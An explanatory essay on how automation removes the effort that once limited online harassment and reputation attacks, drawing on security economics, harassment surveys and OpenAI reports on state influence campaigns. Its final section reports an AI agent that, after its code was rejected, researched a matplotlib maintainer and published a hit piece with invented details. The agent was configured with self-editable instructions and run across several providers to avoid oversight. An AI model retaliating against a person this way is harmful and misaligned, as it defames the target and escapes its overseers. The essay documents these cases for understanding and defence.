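# Loss of human effort costs as a defence against harassment and reputation attacks

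## How the effort of abuse protected most people

Online harassment is repeated or severe hostile contact or publication aimed at a particular person. It includes threats, stalking through social media, floods of insults and posting someone's home address. A reputation attack means publishing false or distorted claims to lower other people's opinion of a person or an organisation, and some of these attacks are legally defamation. Either may involve astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like the independent views of many people.

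Until the early 2020s, people did most of the work of harassment and reputation attacks by hand. Someone had to choose a victim, read about them, write the messages, open the accounts and post the results. An attack's effort cost is the human time and skill it takes, and this limited how many people one attacker could reach. Software can now do much of this work. An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) connected to tools like a web browser, so that it can carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. An agent can be hard to trace to its operator. When one published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, the operator came forward only later, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on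 Me*.

Sameer Hinduja, a social scientist at the Cyberbullying Research Center, argued in May 2023 that effort had been a form of protection. Hinduja wrote that harassing messages may have had limited impact in the past because producing them by hand takes "at least some time, creativity, and effort", and they come one after another. Automation removes that limit. *Generative AI as a Vector for Harassment and Harm* (2023), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reproduced the central passage of this argument. Hinduja also gave the example of a malicious person who might need days or weeks to build a complete dossier from a teenager's captions, comments, pictures and livestreams, which a language model could do in minutes.

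Hinduja also expected two group tactics to take less effort. In dogpiling, many accounts post hostile comments at one person in a short time. In report brigading, many accounts send a platform false complaints so that it suspends the victim. Hinduja had not yet seen a news story about either being automated, so this was a forecast. Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) similarly claim in *Tipping point*, a study for UN Women, that believable abusive material, such as faked video, has suddenly become much easier and cheaper to produce since late 2022.

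### Practical obscurity

Lawyers described this sort of protection for privacy long before chatbots. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) observed that society often prevents unwanted conduct without a law against it, because the conduct is too much trouble. Some barriers, such as fences, are built for this purpose. Others are by-products of the state of technology, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints. The standard example is a paper court file containing someone's financial details. Anyone could lawfully read it, but only by visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and searching through possibly thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so the details stayed private in practice. That protection disappeared once courts put searchable files on public websites.

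Surden compares the change to the repeal of a privacy statute. Everyone would know that a repeal had taken away a right, but a new technology that makes searching easier removes the same protection without anyone having decided on it. Policymakers tend to notice late because a barrier that works attracts no attention. Surden advises looking for interests that are protected only because violating them is difficult, and deciding whether they deserve legal protection before it becomes easier.

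The U.S. Supreme Court had already accepted the underlying idea in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about a request for the FBI's criminal-history summary, or "rap sheet", on a man named Medico. The requesters argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest left because the events in the summary had once been public. The Court sided with the government, which wanted to preserve the "practical obscurity" of such records. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations around the country and a single computerised summary of them.

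Harassment fits this pattern with two qualifications. Surden was mostly interested in barriers that stop a behaviour almost completely, whereas the effort of harassment never stopped anyone willing to spend an evening on it. Surden also points out that structural constraints are crude and block harmless conduct along with harmful conduct. The hours needed to document and publish an accusation discouraged people with true accusations too, so making writing easier helps some honest complainants as well as malicious ones. Unlike the effort required, a law can at least in principle separate the two groups.

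### Herley's model

The argument that effort limits attacks comes from computer security. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) tried to explain why only a small fraction of the roughly two billion people then online seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he points out that not every user can face a dedicated attacker who will try everything, as security engineers usually assume, because users would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one.

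Herley assumes instead that an attacker wants a profit. An attack is worth making only if

E{G} − C > 0

where G is the gain, E{G} is its average over all attempts including the failures, and C is the full cost, including the cost of finding a suitable victim and of turning a stolen password into money. Attacks then divide according to how their cost grows with N, the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of victims adds very little:

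C(2N) ≪ 2C(N)

Phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to collect passwords, is the usual case. Once the equipment is in place, ten million emails cost barely more than five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* puts it. A targeted attack needs separate work for each victim, so its cost rises in proportion to their number:

C(N) ∝ N

On Herley's figures, $2,800 would pay for either a campaign of 350 million spam emails or one hour of minimum-wage labour on each of 386 people. The spammer therefore reaches about 900,000 times as many people for the same money. To earn as much, the targeted attacker has to succeed far more often, take far more from each victim, or both. Personal attention does raise the success rate, but by much less than the difference in reach. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised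 ones fooled 72%, which is 4.5 times as many.

An attacker who targets individuals has to look for unusually valuable victims, and their value has to be both visible from outside and concentrated in a few people, as wealth and fame are. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker after money does best to ignore nearly everyone. Herley uses this to explain why "most users never experience most attacks". Their defences may be poor, but attacking them is not worth the effort.

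Finding the few people worth attacking takes effort. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker breaks even with one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else, and such signs are rare. Researching potential victims can also take more effort than it is worth. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, notes that learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

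Herley classed any attack that requires work on each victim as targeted, because in 2010 a person had to do that work. Language models undermine this assumption, since a program can now read each victim's posts and write to them about something in those posts, such as their dog, without taking up any person's time.

### Spite and weak motives

The model fits harassment badly in one respect. Herley restricted it to crime for money and left the question of who is most at risk from other attacks to future research. A thief who gets into an account still has to extract cash from it, which Herley regards as the hard part, but a harasser's goal is the damage itself. In Herley's own example, attackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of the journalist Mat Honan, took over a Twitter account and wiped several of Honan's devices. The attack destroyed Honan's digital life, though Herley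 comments that anyone hoping to make money from it would have been disappointed.

An abuser acting out of spite also has a particular victim in mind. A thief who finds one person too much work moves on to another, but a stalker will not accept a substitute. The stalker often knows where the target lives and may think that harming them is worth any number of evenings. In Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026), a survey of 10,000 women by a company that sells privacy services, about 40% of those who had suffered online abuse said that someone they knew personally was responsible. The effort abuse required gave these women little protection from people they knew, so they lose little protection from them when abuse takes less effort.

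The same reasoning predicts who loses when attacks take less effort. Suppose g is what an attacker gains from harming a given person, measured in the hours or money they would give up for it. They attack if g is greater than C, the hours or money an attack takes. If C falls from C₀ to C₁, everyone whose g exceeded C₀ was already attacking, so the new attacks come from people whose g lies between C₁ and C₀. These people have weaker motives, such as annoyance at a review or a small grievance as a customer. Part of g comes from the attention an attack attracts, and a smear against a senator attracts more than one against a school librarian. The added victims should therefore be less prominent, on average, than the old ones.

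This needs two qualifications. First, C differs between people because it depends partly on skill. Someone with a fierce grudge who writes badly and cannot program may have had a high C, and a tool that makes attacks easy enables that person to attack, as well as people who are only mildly annoyed. Second, the condition only determines whether an attack happens at all. A determined stalker who was never deterred can use the same tool to send more messages from more accounts, so existing victims may fare worse even if their number does not change.

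Among the women Incogni surveyed, 41% of those in highly visible jobs had experienced online abuse, compared with 31% of those in less visible ones. The rate among women in journalism and the media was 55%. Abuse was more common among prominent women, as the model implies, but it was spread much more evenly than wealth is in the distribution Herley had in mind. Even when abuse took human effort, it reached many women in less visible jobs.

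### Six parts of an attacker's cost

"Cost" so far has been a single number, which hides the fact that automation does not reduce all of it equally. It is the sum of six things:

C = finding a target + researching them + writing + obtaining accounts + reaching an audience + expected punishment

Finding a target takes a stalker no effort, but an extortionist has to work at it, as does a campaign that wants to intimidate everyone on one side of a dispute. Herley's argument about rare victims and poor signs applies to both. Research means compiling the dossier, which Hinduja expected to shrink from weeks of work to minutes. Writing means composing the messages and varying them, since platforms filter repeated or obviously abusive text. Hinduja mentions a simple way around these filters, which is to replace letters in offensive words with numbers or full stops.

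An abuser needs a supply of accounts because platforms close them, and because posing as fifty people takes fifty accounts. Reaching an audience takes further effort. A threat needs only one reader, but a false accusation does little to a reputation if nobody sees it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Thinking Through Generative AI Harms Among Users on Online Platforms* (2023) quotes Hinduja's point from November 2023 that even when a person writes the hateful post, generated accounts can spread it to more people by liking, sharing and commenting on it. Whether this works depends on how well the platform recognises false engagement, so a better language model does not guarantee success.

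In a formula Surden takes from the economist Gary Becker, expected punishment is the chance that someone detects the offence, times the chance that a sanction follows, times the size of the sanction. For online abuse, the chances of detection and sanction already look small. Of the women in Incogni's survey who had experienced abuse, half had reported it to the platform and only 15% had gone to the police. An agent could lower or raise the expected punishment, because it puts some distance between the operator and the message but may also leave records with the companies that supply the model and the accounts.

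Suppose, as an invented example, that a person needs five hours to find, research and write about one target. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that time is worth $36.25. Suppose also that an agent does the same work for $3 of computing, after its operator has spent ten hours setting it up.

| Illustrative figures | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours, 1,000 targets | 5,000 | 10 |
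| Human hours, 2,000 targets | 10,000 | 10 |
| Total cost with labour, 1,000 targets | $36,250 | $3,072.50 |
| Total cost with labour, 2,000 targets | $72,500 | $6,072.50 |

An attack by the agent costs about a twelfth as much as one done by hand, but it is still a targeted attack in Herley's sense, because attacking twice as many people costs almost exactly twice as much. Each victim costs $3, about 375,000 times as much as each recipient of the spam Herley describes. But attacking twice as many people takes the operator no more time, and time was probably the tighter limit. Someone with ten spare hours a week could attack about a hundred people a year by hand. With an agent, the same person would run out of money or accounts before running out of time.

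If accounts, audience and expected punishment together come to $20 per target, and the agent does nothing to reduce them, an attack costs $56.25 by hand and $23 with an agent, leaving aside the set-up. The agent cuts the first three parts of the cost by 92% but the total by only 59%, and $20 of the remaining $23 comes from things that a language model does not supply. The $20 is a guess. If the true figure is near zero, little cost remains to deter someone with a mild grudge, and if it is several hundred dollars, cheaper writing hardly changes the total.

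### The target's work

Refuting a false claim usually takes more effort than making one. The claim only has to sound plausible, but the target must work out exactly what it alleges, find records that contradict it, write an explanation and get it to the people who read the original, many of whom will not come back. Some claims can be refuted only by proving that something never happened. Programmers call a version of this Brandolini's law, after the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, who remarked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. His "order of magnitude" is not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that refutation takes more work. If each reply takes two hours, answering twenty allegations takes a working week, and an AI agent can write that many within an hour.

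When people wrote allegations themselves, an attacker had to put in at least some effort for every hour the target lost. This was never a fair exchange, but it limited how much of the target's time an attacker could take up.

Direct abuse burdens the target in a similar way. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* criticises platforms for relying on reactive tools, which require people to encounter abuse, often repeatedly, before anyone deals with it. Many targets withdraw instead. Among the abused women in Incogni's survey, 44% had deleted or restricted social media accounts and 39% had censored themselves. PEN America examines an alternative in which software detects and quarantines probable abuse, and the target decides later whether to look at it.

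There is some mathematical support for filters of this kind. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models an intruder who must get through n defences, each of which fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through them all is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When L and pⁿ are small, N ≈ L/pⁿ, so the number of attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially as the defender adds layers. Ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance that any of five attackers gets through to about one in a thousand, and a modest number of further layers is enough for millions of attempts.

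Lohn's result concerns intrusion into computer networks and applies only partly to harassment and reputation attacks. The formula assumes that defences fail independently. A hostile message passes through several filters on its way to an inbox, but these tend to examine the same text, so a message that gets past one is more likely to get past the next. A false article on a public website does not have to pass any of the target's filters, because its readers are other people.

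### Harassment was already common

An obvious objection to this thesis is that many people were harassed while harassment still took effort. *The State of Online Harassment* (Vogels, 2021) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,093 US adults from September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It asked about six behaviours: offensive name-calling, purposeful embarrassment, stalking, physical threats, sexual harassment and sustained harassment. It found that 41% of adults had experienced at least one of them online, and half of those harassed thought their political views were the reason. At least one of the last four behaviours, which Vogels classes as more severe, had affected 25% of adults, up from 15% in 2014 and 18% in 2017. This rise came well before anyone could automate severe harassment, so it must have had another cause.

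The most common behaviours reported were name-calling, at 31%, and embarrassment, at 26%. An insult takes seconds, so the effort involved would not have prevented it. Stalking and sustained harassment do take time, and 11% of adults reported each. Almost nine in ten therefore did not report each of these behaviours, as we would expect from Herley's argument. But 11% is still a lot of people whom the effort required did not protect.

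Abuse of whole groups has always been easy to scale, because one hateful post reaches everyone who scrolls past it. In Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026), a British survey, 77% of adult internet users had seen hateful content in the previous year. Seeing such content is different from being personally targeted, and only abuse of individuals ever required much work per victim.

In newer surveys of targets, harassment is common, but respondents so far attribute little of it to AI. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US civil-rights organisation, found that 56% of Americans had experienced online hate or harassment at some point in their lives (ADL, 2024). Its full survey, *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), found that 22% had experienced severe harassment in the preceding 12 months. Pew asked different questions, so these figures do not extend its trend. Incogni found that the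 share of women reporting abuse rose from 23% to 27% in a year, though its researchers think greater openness about the subject may explain some of the rise. Only about 1% of the women reported AI impersonation, deepfakes or AI-assisted stalking. On a separate question, nearly 10% of those who had been abused named bots or AI as a source. Both figures are uncertain because victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

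Women in public life report much more abuse. Posetti and colleagues surveyed journalists, activists and human rights defenders in late 2025. About 70% of the women had experienced online violence through their work, and 24% said that some of it had involved AI. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and warn that the results do not generalise. Language models spread across the world between 2020 and 2025, but the share of women journalists and media workers who had experienced online violence was 73% in 2020 and 75% in 2025, a difference that is not statistically significant.

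That result is only weak evidence against the thesis, because these women are visible, many people have strong feelings about them, and three-quarters were already targets. If effort mainly deters people with weak motives, making attacks easier should have the least effect on whether women like these become targets, and the most effect on people whom nobody previously thought worth the effort. A survey that tracked sustained harassment of obscure people by strangers would be a much better test, but none of these surveys isolates that group.

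Pile-ons are the harder part of the objection to answer. If a thousand people each spend one minute insulting the same person, the victim receives nearly 17 hours of hostility, but no participant has made a noticeable effort. The communication scholar Alice Marwick calls this networked harassment. She says it typically begins when someone accuses a person of breaking a community's moral rules. An account with many followers then spreads the accusation, and members of the community send abuse they regard as justified. In Incogni's survey, 27% of the abused women said the abuse had come from multiple people.

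In these cases the effort of writing protected no one, because each member of the crowd had to write very little. What protected people was the difficulty of reaching an audience and gathering a crowd. Somebody had to make an accusation that angered many strangers, and somebody with a following had to pass it on. Most private grudges never got that far. An operator who can run a thousand convincing accounts does not have to persuade anyone, so for this kind of attack, how much accounts cost and how long they last matter more than the cost of text.

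## Paid staff and language models in state harassment and influence campaigns

Abuse takes effort, but governments can pay people to do it. Two sets of US criminal charges indicate roughly how many people large campaigns employed before language models could write for them. One concerns a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online, and the other concerns Chinese police officers who harassed dissidents abroad.

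### Troll farms before language models

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts. A US grand jury indicted it in 2018 on charges including conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that enforce disclosure of foreign involvement in politics. According to the Justice Department's summary, the company employed hundreds of people for its online operations on an annual budget of millions of dollars. Some invented personas, and others provided technical and administrative support. The company had departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. In 2014 it set up a "translator project" aimed at the US population, and by July 2016 more than 80 employees were working on it. Two of the defendants allegedly travelled to the United States to collect intelligence.

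The Week's *The Russian digital agency Mueller indicted ran like 'a propaganda startup'*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the budget at about $1.25 million a month, or $15 million a year, and mentions performance targets and internal audits. Much of that money may have had nothing to do with Americans, since only some of the wider operation's activities were directed at the United States, according to another 2018 Justice Department complaint. Labour is easier to estimate. If the 80 people on the translator project worked forty-hour weeks, they supplied 3,200 hours a week, and a good part of that time must have gone on writing passable English.

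The Chinese case is closer to harassment in the strict sense, because the officers chose particular victims. In April 2023 US prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment. Lawfare describes their unit, the 912 Special Project Working Group, as a task force for targeting Chinese dissidents around the world. The 34 include former members, so the figure is not the unit's headcount at any one time. The unit created thousands of fake profiles on Twitter, Facebook and elsewhere, according to Engadget's *DOJ alleges China used a troll farm to target Chinese government critics*. Many of the profiles in the prosecutors' screenshots had a dozen followers or fewer.

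Stars and Stripes (2023) recounts one of the incidents in the court documents. On 15 September 2021, a Facebook account in the name of Marlon Pindos, supposedly someone in the Philippines, shared a video attacking a critic of Beijing who had fled to New York, with the caption "brags and cheats every day". Other accounts soon joined in, and one in the name of Lacey Sutton called the critic "really disgusting". An ordinary pile-on needs an accusation that angers many strangers, but here the police supplied the crowd themselves by paying staff to run a stock of accounts.

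Prosecution did little to make the harassment harder to carry out, because all 34 defendants were believed to be in China and were still at large when the Justice Department announced the charges.

### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is a more recent account of the same sort of work. The company had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had been using it to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The evidence is therefore mostly one official's description of the work, in reports that may well have exaggerated its success. OpenAI matched several of the claims to public posts, some through rare hashtags, but could not check others.

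One of the reports claimed that 300 operators in the user's province were running influence operations, and others mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The teams used thousands of accounts on Chinese platforms and more than 300 foreign ones. The user referred to over 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics.

ChatGPT did very little of this work beyond editing the reports. In October 2025 the user also asked it to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, with negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead. According to the user, the teams relied on models running on their own machines, mostly Chinese open-weight ones such as DeepSeek and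 Qwen, for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork. A refusal by one company prevents little when the attacker has other models that nobody else can switch off.

According to the user, people still did the tasks that required physical presence or an official position. The user described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographing the posters and circulating the pictures online as if they were genuine. The user also said that operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law, and that others forged documents from a US county court to try to get a platform to take down an account. A model that writes well would not have made any of these tasks much easier.

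The operators said they had targeted Hui Bo, a critic on X, by posting abusive replies, provoking Hui into arguing back, and then filing thousands of reports accusing Hui of breaking the platform's rules. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts resembling Hui's, so that people searching for the real one would find a fake. OpenAI could not confirm the false reports, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and X's search results showed many impostors. The operators used more than 50 fake accounts against another X user, sent that person terrorist images by direct message, and sometimes backed up their complaints with AI-generated screenshots. In 2023 they had spread an obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive.

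This is the report brigading that Hinduja had expected models to automate, though it is unclear how much of it was automated. The hours of work involved do not deter a state that assigns hundreds of staff to silencing its critics, just as they never deterred the determined stalker. Models would make a larger difference to an attacker with similar aims but without staff to assign to the work, such as a company, a political faction or a wealthy individual.

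OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a group of accounts that seemed to support the Chinese government's priorities asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks, but this probably did little to protect Li, since a person can write a short insult in seconds.

### Russian and Iranian campaigns

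The Russian network Rybar, which has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, used ChatGPT in a more predictable way. The February report describes a user who generated batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts. The same user had ChatGPT edit or translate proposals for interfering in African politics through local agents and large public events. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, so the operators evidently still expected influence campaigns to be expensive, even with generated text.

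In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes two further campaigns. A Russian group had set up a "Social Research Center" in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they produced much of the centre's published research themselves, in good faith. The Russians used ChatGPT for some forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it mainly to write internal reports to a superior.

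One of the group's most successful tricks needed hardly any text. The operators claimed to have sent emails from a fake address at the education authority in Lima, telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a comment from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The trick required knowing which name would cause offence in Poland, but anyone could have written such an email in 2010.

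The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists, and *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how it got their work published. The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission guidelines and asked how well the draft met them. They approved the suggested revisions, then asked for a covering email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a professional biography for one of the seven. A column by another, "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached a weekly newspaper in Florida through an organisation that had supplied it with articles for years, so the publisher did not check who Hoskins was.

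OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026. One competent writer of English could have produced that many, since it is only six or seven a month. ChatGPT helped the Iranians less with volume than with fluency and editing, which they would otherwise have had to hire someone to provide. The campaign also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, where the aim was volume, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

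Reach varied widely across these campaigns, even between posts generated from a single prompt. OpenAI rates whole campaigns on the Breakout Scale from 1 to 6, where category 4 means that material has reached mainstream media.

| Material | Where it appeared | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet from a Rybar batch | X account with over 600,000 followers | Over 150,000 views |
| Another tweet from the same batch | X account with 827 followers | 57 views |
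| Videos attacking Takaichi | New YouTube channel | Four views at most |
| Iranian comments | Social media | Category 2 |
| Iranian articles | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Category 4 |
| Russian forgeries and front organisation | Latin American and Polish press | Category 5 |

The two Rybar tweets come close to a controlled comparison because one model wrote both in response to one prompt. The difference came from the account with 600,000 followers, which ChatGPT cannot provide. Similarly, OpenAI concludes from the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed in two and a half years that campaigns tended to reach further when they got material into real news outlets than when they relied on fake accounts. The Category 5 rating calls for some caution because the Russian operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

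OpenAI concluded that the two October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of how much its product helps propagandists, but according to The Jerusalem Post, it also acknowledged that AI had given the operators greater scale, efficiency and fluency.

### The warning about AI swarms

All of these campaigns kept people in charge. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about campaigns that would hardly need them. They cite existing findings that generative tools can increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible, and can cheaply produce falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans. The next step, they argue, is a swarm of malicious agents that work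 together. Each agent would keep a persistent identity, with its own history and manner, and the group would adapt to its audience by imitating human social behaviour. To an onlooker, the swarm would look like a community whose members happened to agree.

Parts of this have already happened. The Rybar user generated different comments for different accounts from one prompt. The Iranian journalists had persistent identities, some with profiles on several platforms. Mina also describes a case that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in September 2026. An operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate the activist's style, then used the output in conversations with people who did not know they were talking to an impostor. In another case, operators linked to security services used AI to identify the people behind anonymous accounts.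 Both techniques would be useful to a harasser.

Fraudsters also use language models to adapt conversations to each target. OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked men in Indonesia what type of woman they were looking for. It then sent them to Telegram, where they received both automated replies and messages from staff. Human "mentors" used ChatGPT to help them press the victims for money. The scammers' notes suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time.

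It is still a forecast that one large group of agents will coordinate itself, keep its identities for months and adjust to the replies it gets, all with little human direction. None of OpenAI's 2026 accounts of state campaigns describes such a swarm. This is weak evidence that none exists, because OpenAI sees only what passes through its own models, and the Chinese teams ran their models locally. A swarm would also have to keep platforms from removing its accounts. By the Chinese user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the Takaichi campaign within days. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say that the effect of swarms is "not predetermined".

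### Why weak propaganda can be strong harassment

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The most direct test so far suggests that the effect can be very small, although many people who fear such campaigns assume that cheap, convincing text changes a lot of minds.

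In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) came up, the chatbot was to argue against the participant's existing view. The researchers then measured opinion with three questions. Across the 2,566 people in the main comparison, the hidden instructions moved opinion in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would take someone from the exact middle to just past the 51st percentile.

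The effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks, and it was about the same for people with strong views as for people with mild ones. One openly persuasive conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as the covert chatbot did. Part of the reason may be that the covert chatbot's average covers everyone assigned to it, including people who rarely raised the subject and so heard few arguments.

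So the weakness does not lie in the models' ability to argue. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But people in a survey have agreed to read what they are shown. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps for this reason, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. As a rough formula,

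people persuaded = N × r × a

where N is the size of the intended audience, r is the share who receive the message and a is the share of those who accept it. Better writing mostly raises a. For the least successful Rybar tweet, N × r was at most 57, so even if one viewer in ten had changed their mind, it would have persuaded about six people. The Iranian comments had the same problem.

Harassment does not depend on this formula. Its intended audience is one person, and r is close to 1 if that person reads their replies and messages. Acceptance hardly matters, because a threat can frighten someone who despises its author, and a hundred insults are unpleasant even if the reader believes none of them. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received more than 300 shares or comments. If only 1% of the posts had been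 replies to a single dissident, that person would have had more than 500 hostile messages to deal with, whether or not anyone else read them.

OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* makes much the same point, warning against judging Chinese operations by likes and retweets when they combine online manipulation with offline coercion. The evidence of harm to the targets is not very solid. The user's reports mentioned dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether, but the user had a strong incentive to report such results to superiors. Hui Bo, Li Ying and the account that received the terrorist images were all still active at the end of November 2025. However, investigators can check on well-known accounts much more easily than they can find an obscure critic who stopped posting.

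Reputation attacks fall somewhere between harassment and propaganda, because they need readers who believe them, though often only a few. The Chinese user described officers making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. Such an accusation has to convince only one person, who may know nothing else about the matter. The experiment on basic income is little guide to how often this would succeed, because its participants already had an opinion of the policy and probably lost nothing by keeping it. An employer, by contrast, may decide it is safer to act on an anonymous accusation, even without quite believing it.

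## The software agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In the state campaigns, staff chose the victims. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a named programmer, and the person running the agent later said nobody had told it to. Much of the agent's work is public, so we can see fairly well which parts of the attack still needed a human.

### The refusal and the attack

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. By early 2026, coding agents had caused a surge in poor contributions, and the project's volunteers had adopted a policy that any new code needed a human who could show that they understood it.

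On 10 February an account called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request, or proposed code change, for matplotlib on GitHub, the site where the project's developers store and discuss their code. A maintainer can either merge a pull request into the project or close it. This one replaced a function with a faster equivalent. According to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, the agent first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and the project's automatic tests failed almost immediately because the two functions treat some arrays differently. The agent then limited the change to three places where the swap was safe and measured a 36% speed-up.

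Shambaugh closed the request, saying that the task was for human contributors. The programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post that the task was labelled "Good first issue" (Willison (2026)), which marks small jobs suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the possible improvement than it would have taken to make it, so that a beginner could learn from the work.

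The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent claimed that Shambaugh was insecure, saw a capable AI as a threat and wanted to protect a "little fiefdom". Its main evidence was that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but not the agent's 36% one. The agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information to use in its argument. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent ignored context and presented invented details as fact.

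The agent then posted a comment under the closed pull request, addressing Shambaugh by username and linking to the article. The link did not work, so the agent deleted the comment and posted another. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's log of the episode, lists these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and records "Research is weaponizable" as one of the lessons. It gives the total time, starting from the code submission, as two hours, but this figure comes from a language model's summary of its own work and may be wrong.

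Within about two days the agent published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. Six days after the attack, the agent's operator posted an anonymous statement calling the whole thing a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record.

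### How the operator set up the agent

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to the tools on a user's own computer. It had come out only weeks earlier. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University, attributes OpenClaw's popularity to its ease of use. Earlier software for building agents required programming, but anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw. An OpenClaw agent acts on standing instructions without waiting for its user to ask.

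The operator gave the agent its own accounts and ran it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw has the model read at the start of each session. Rathbun's version was more combative than OpenClaw's default. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and allowed everything else. It did not mention retaliation. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around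 a model's safety training.

OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the default text includes an invitation to do so. In a mild example from Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user found that an agent had added a short section about things it had learned but left most of the standard text unchanged.

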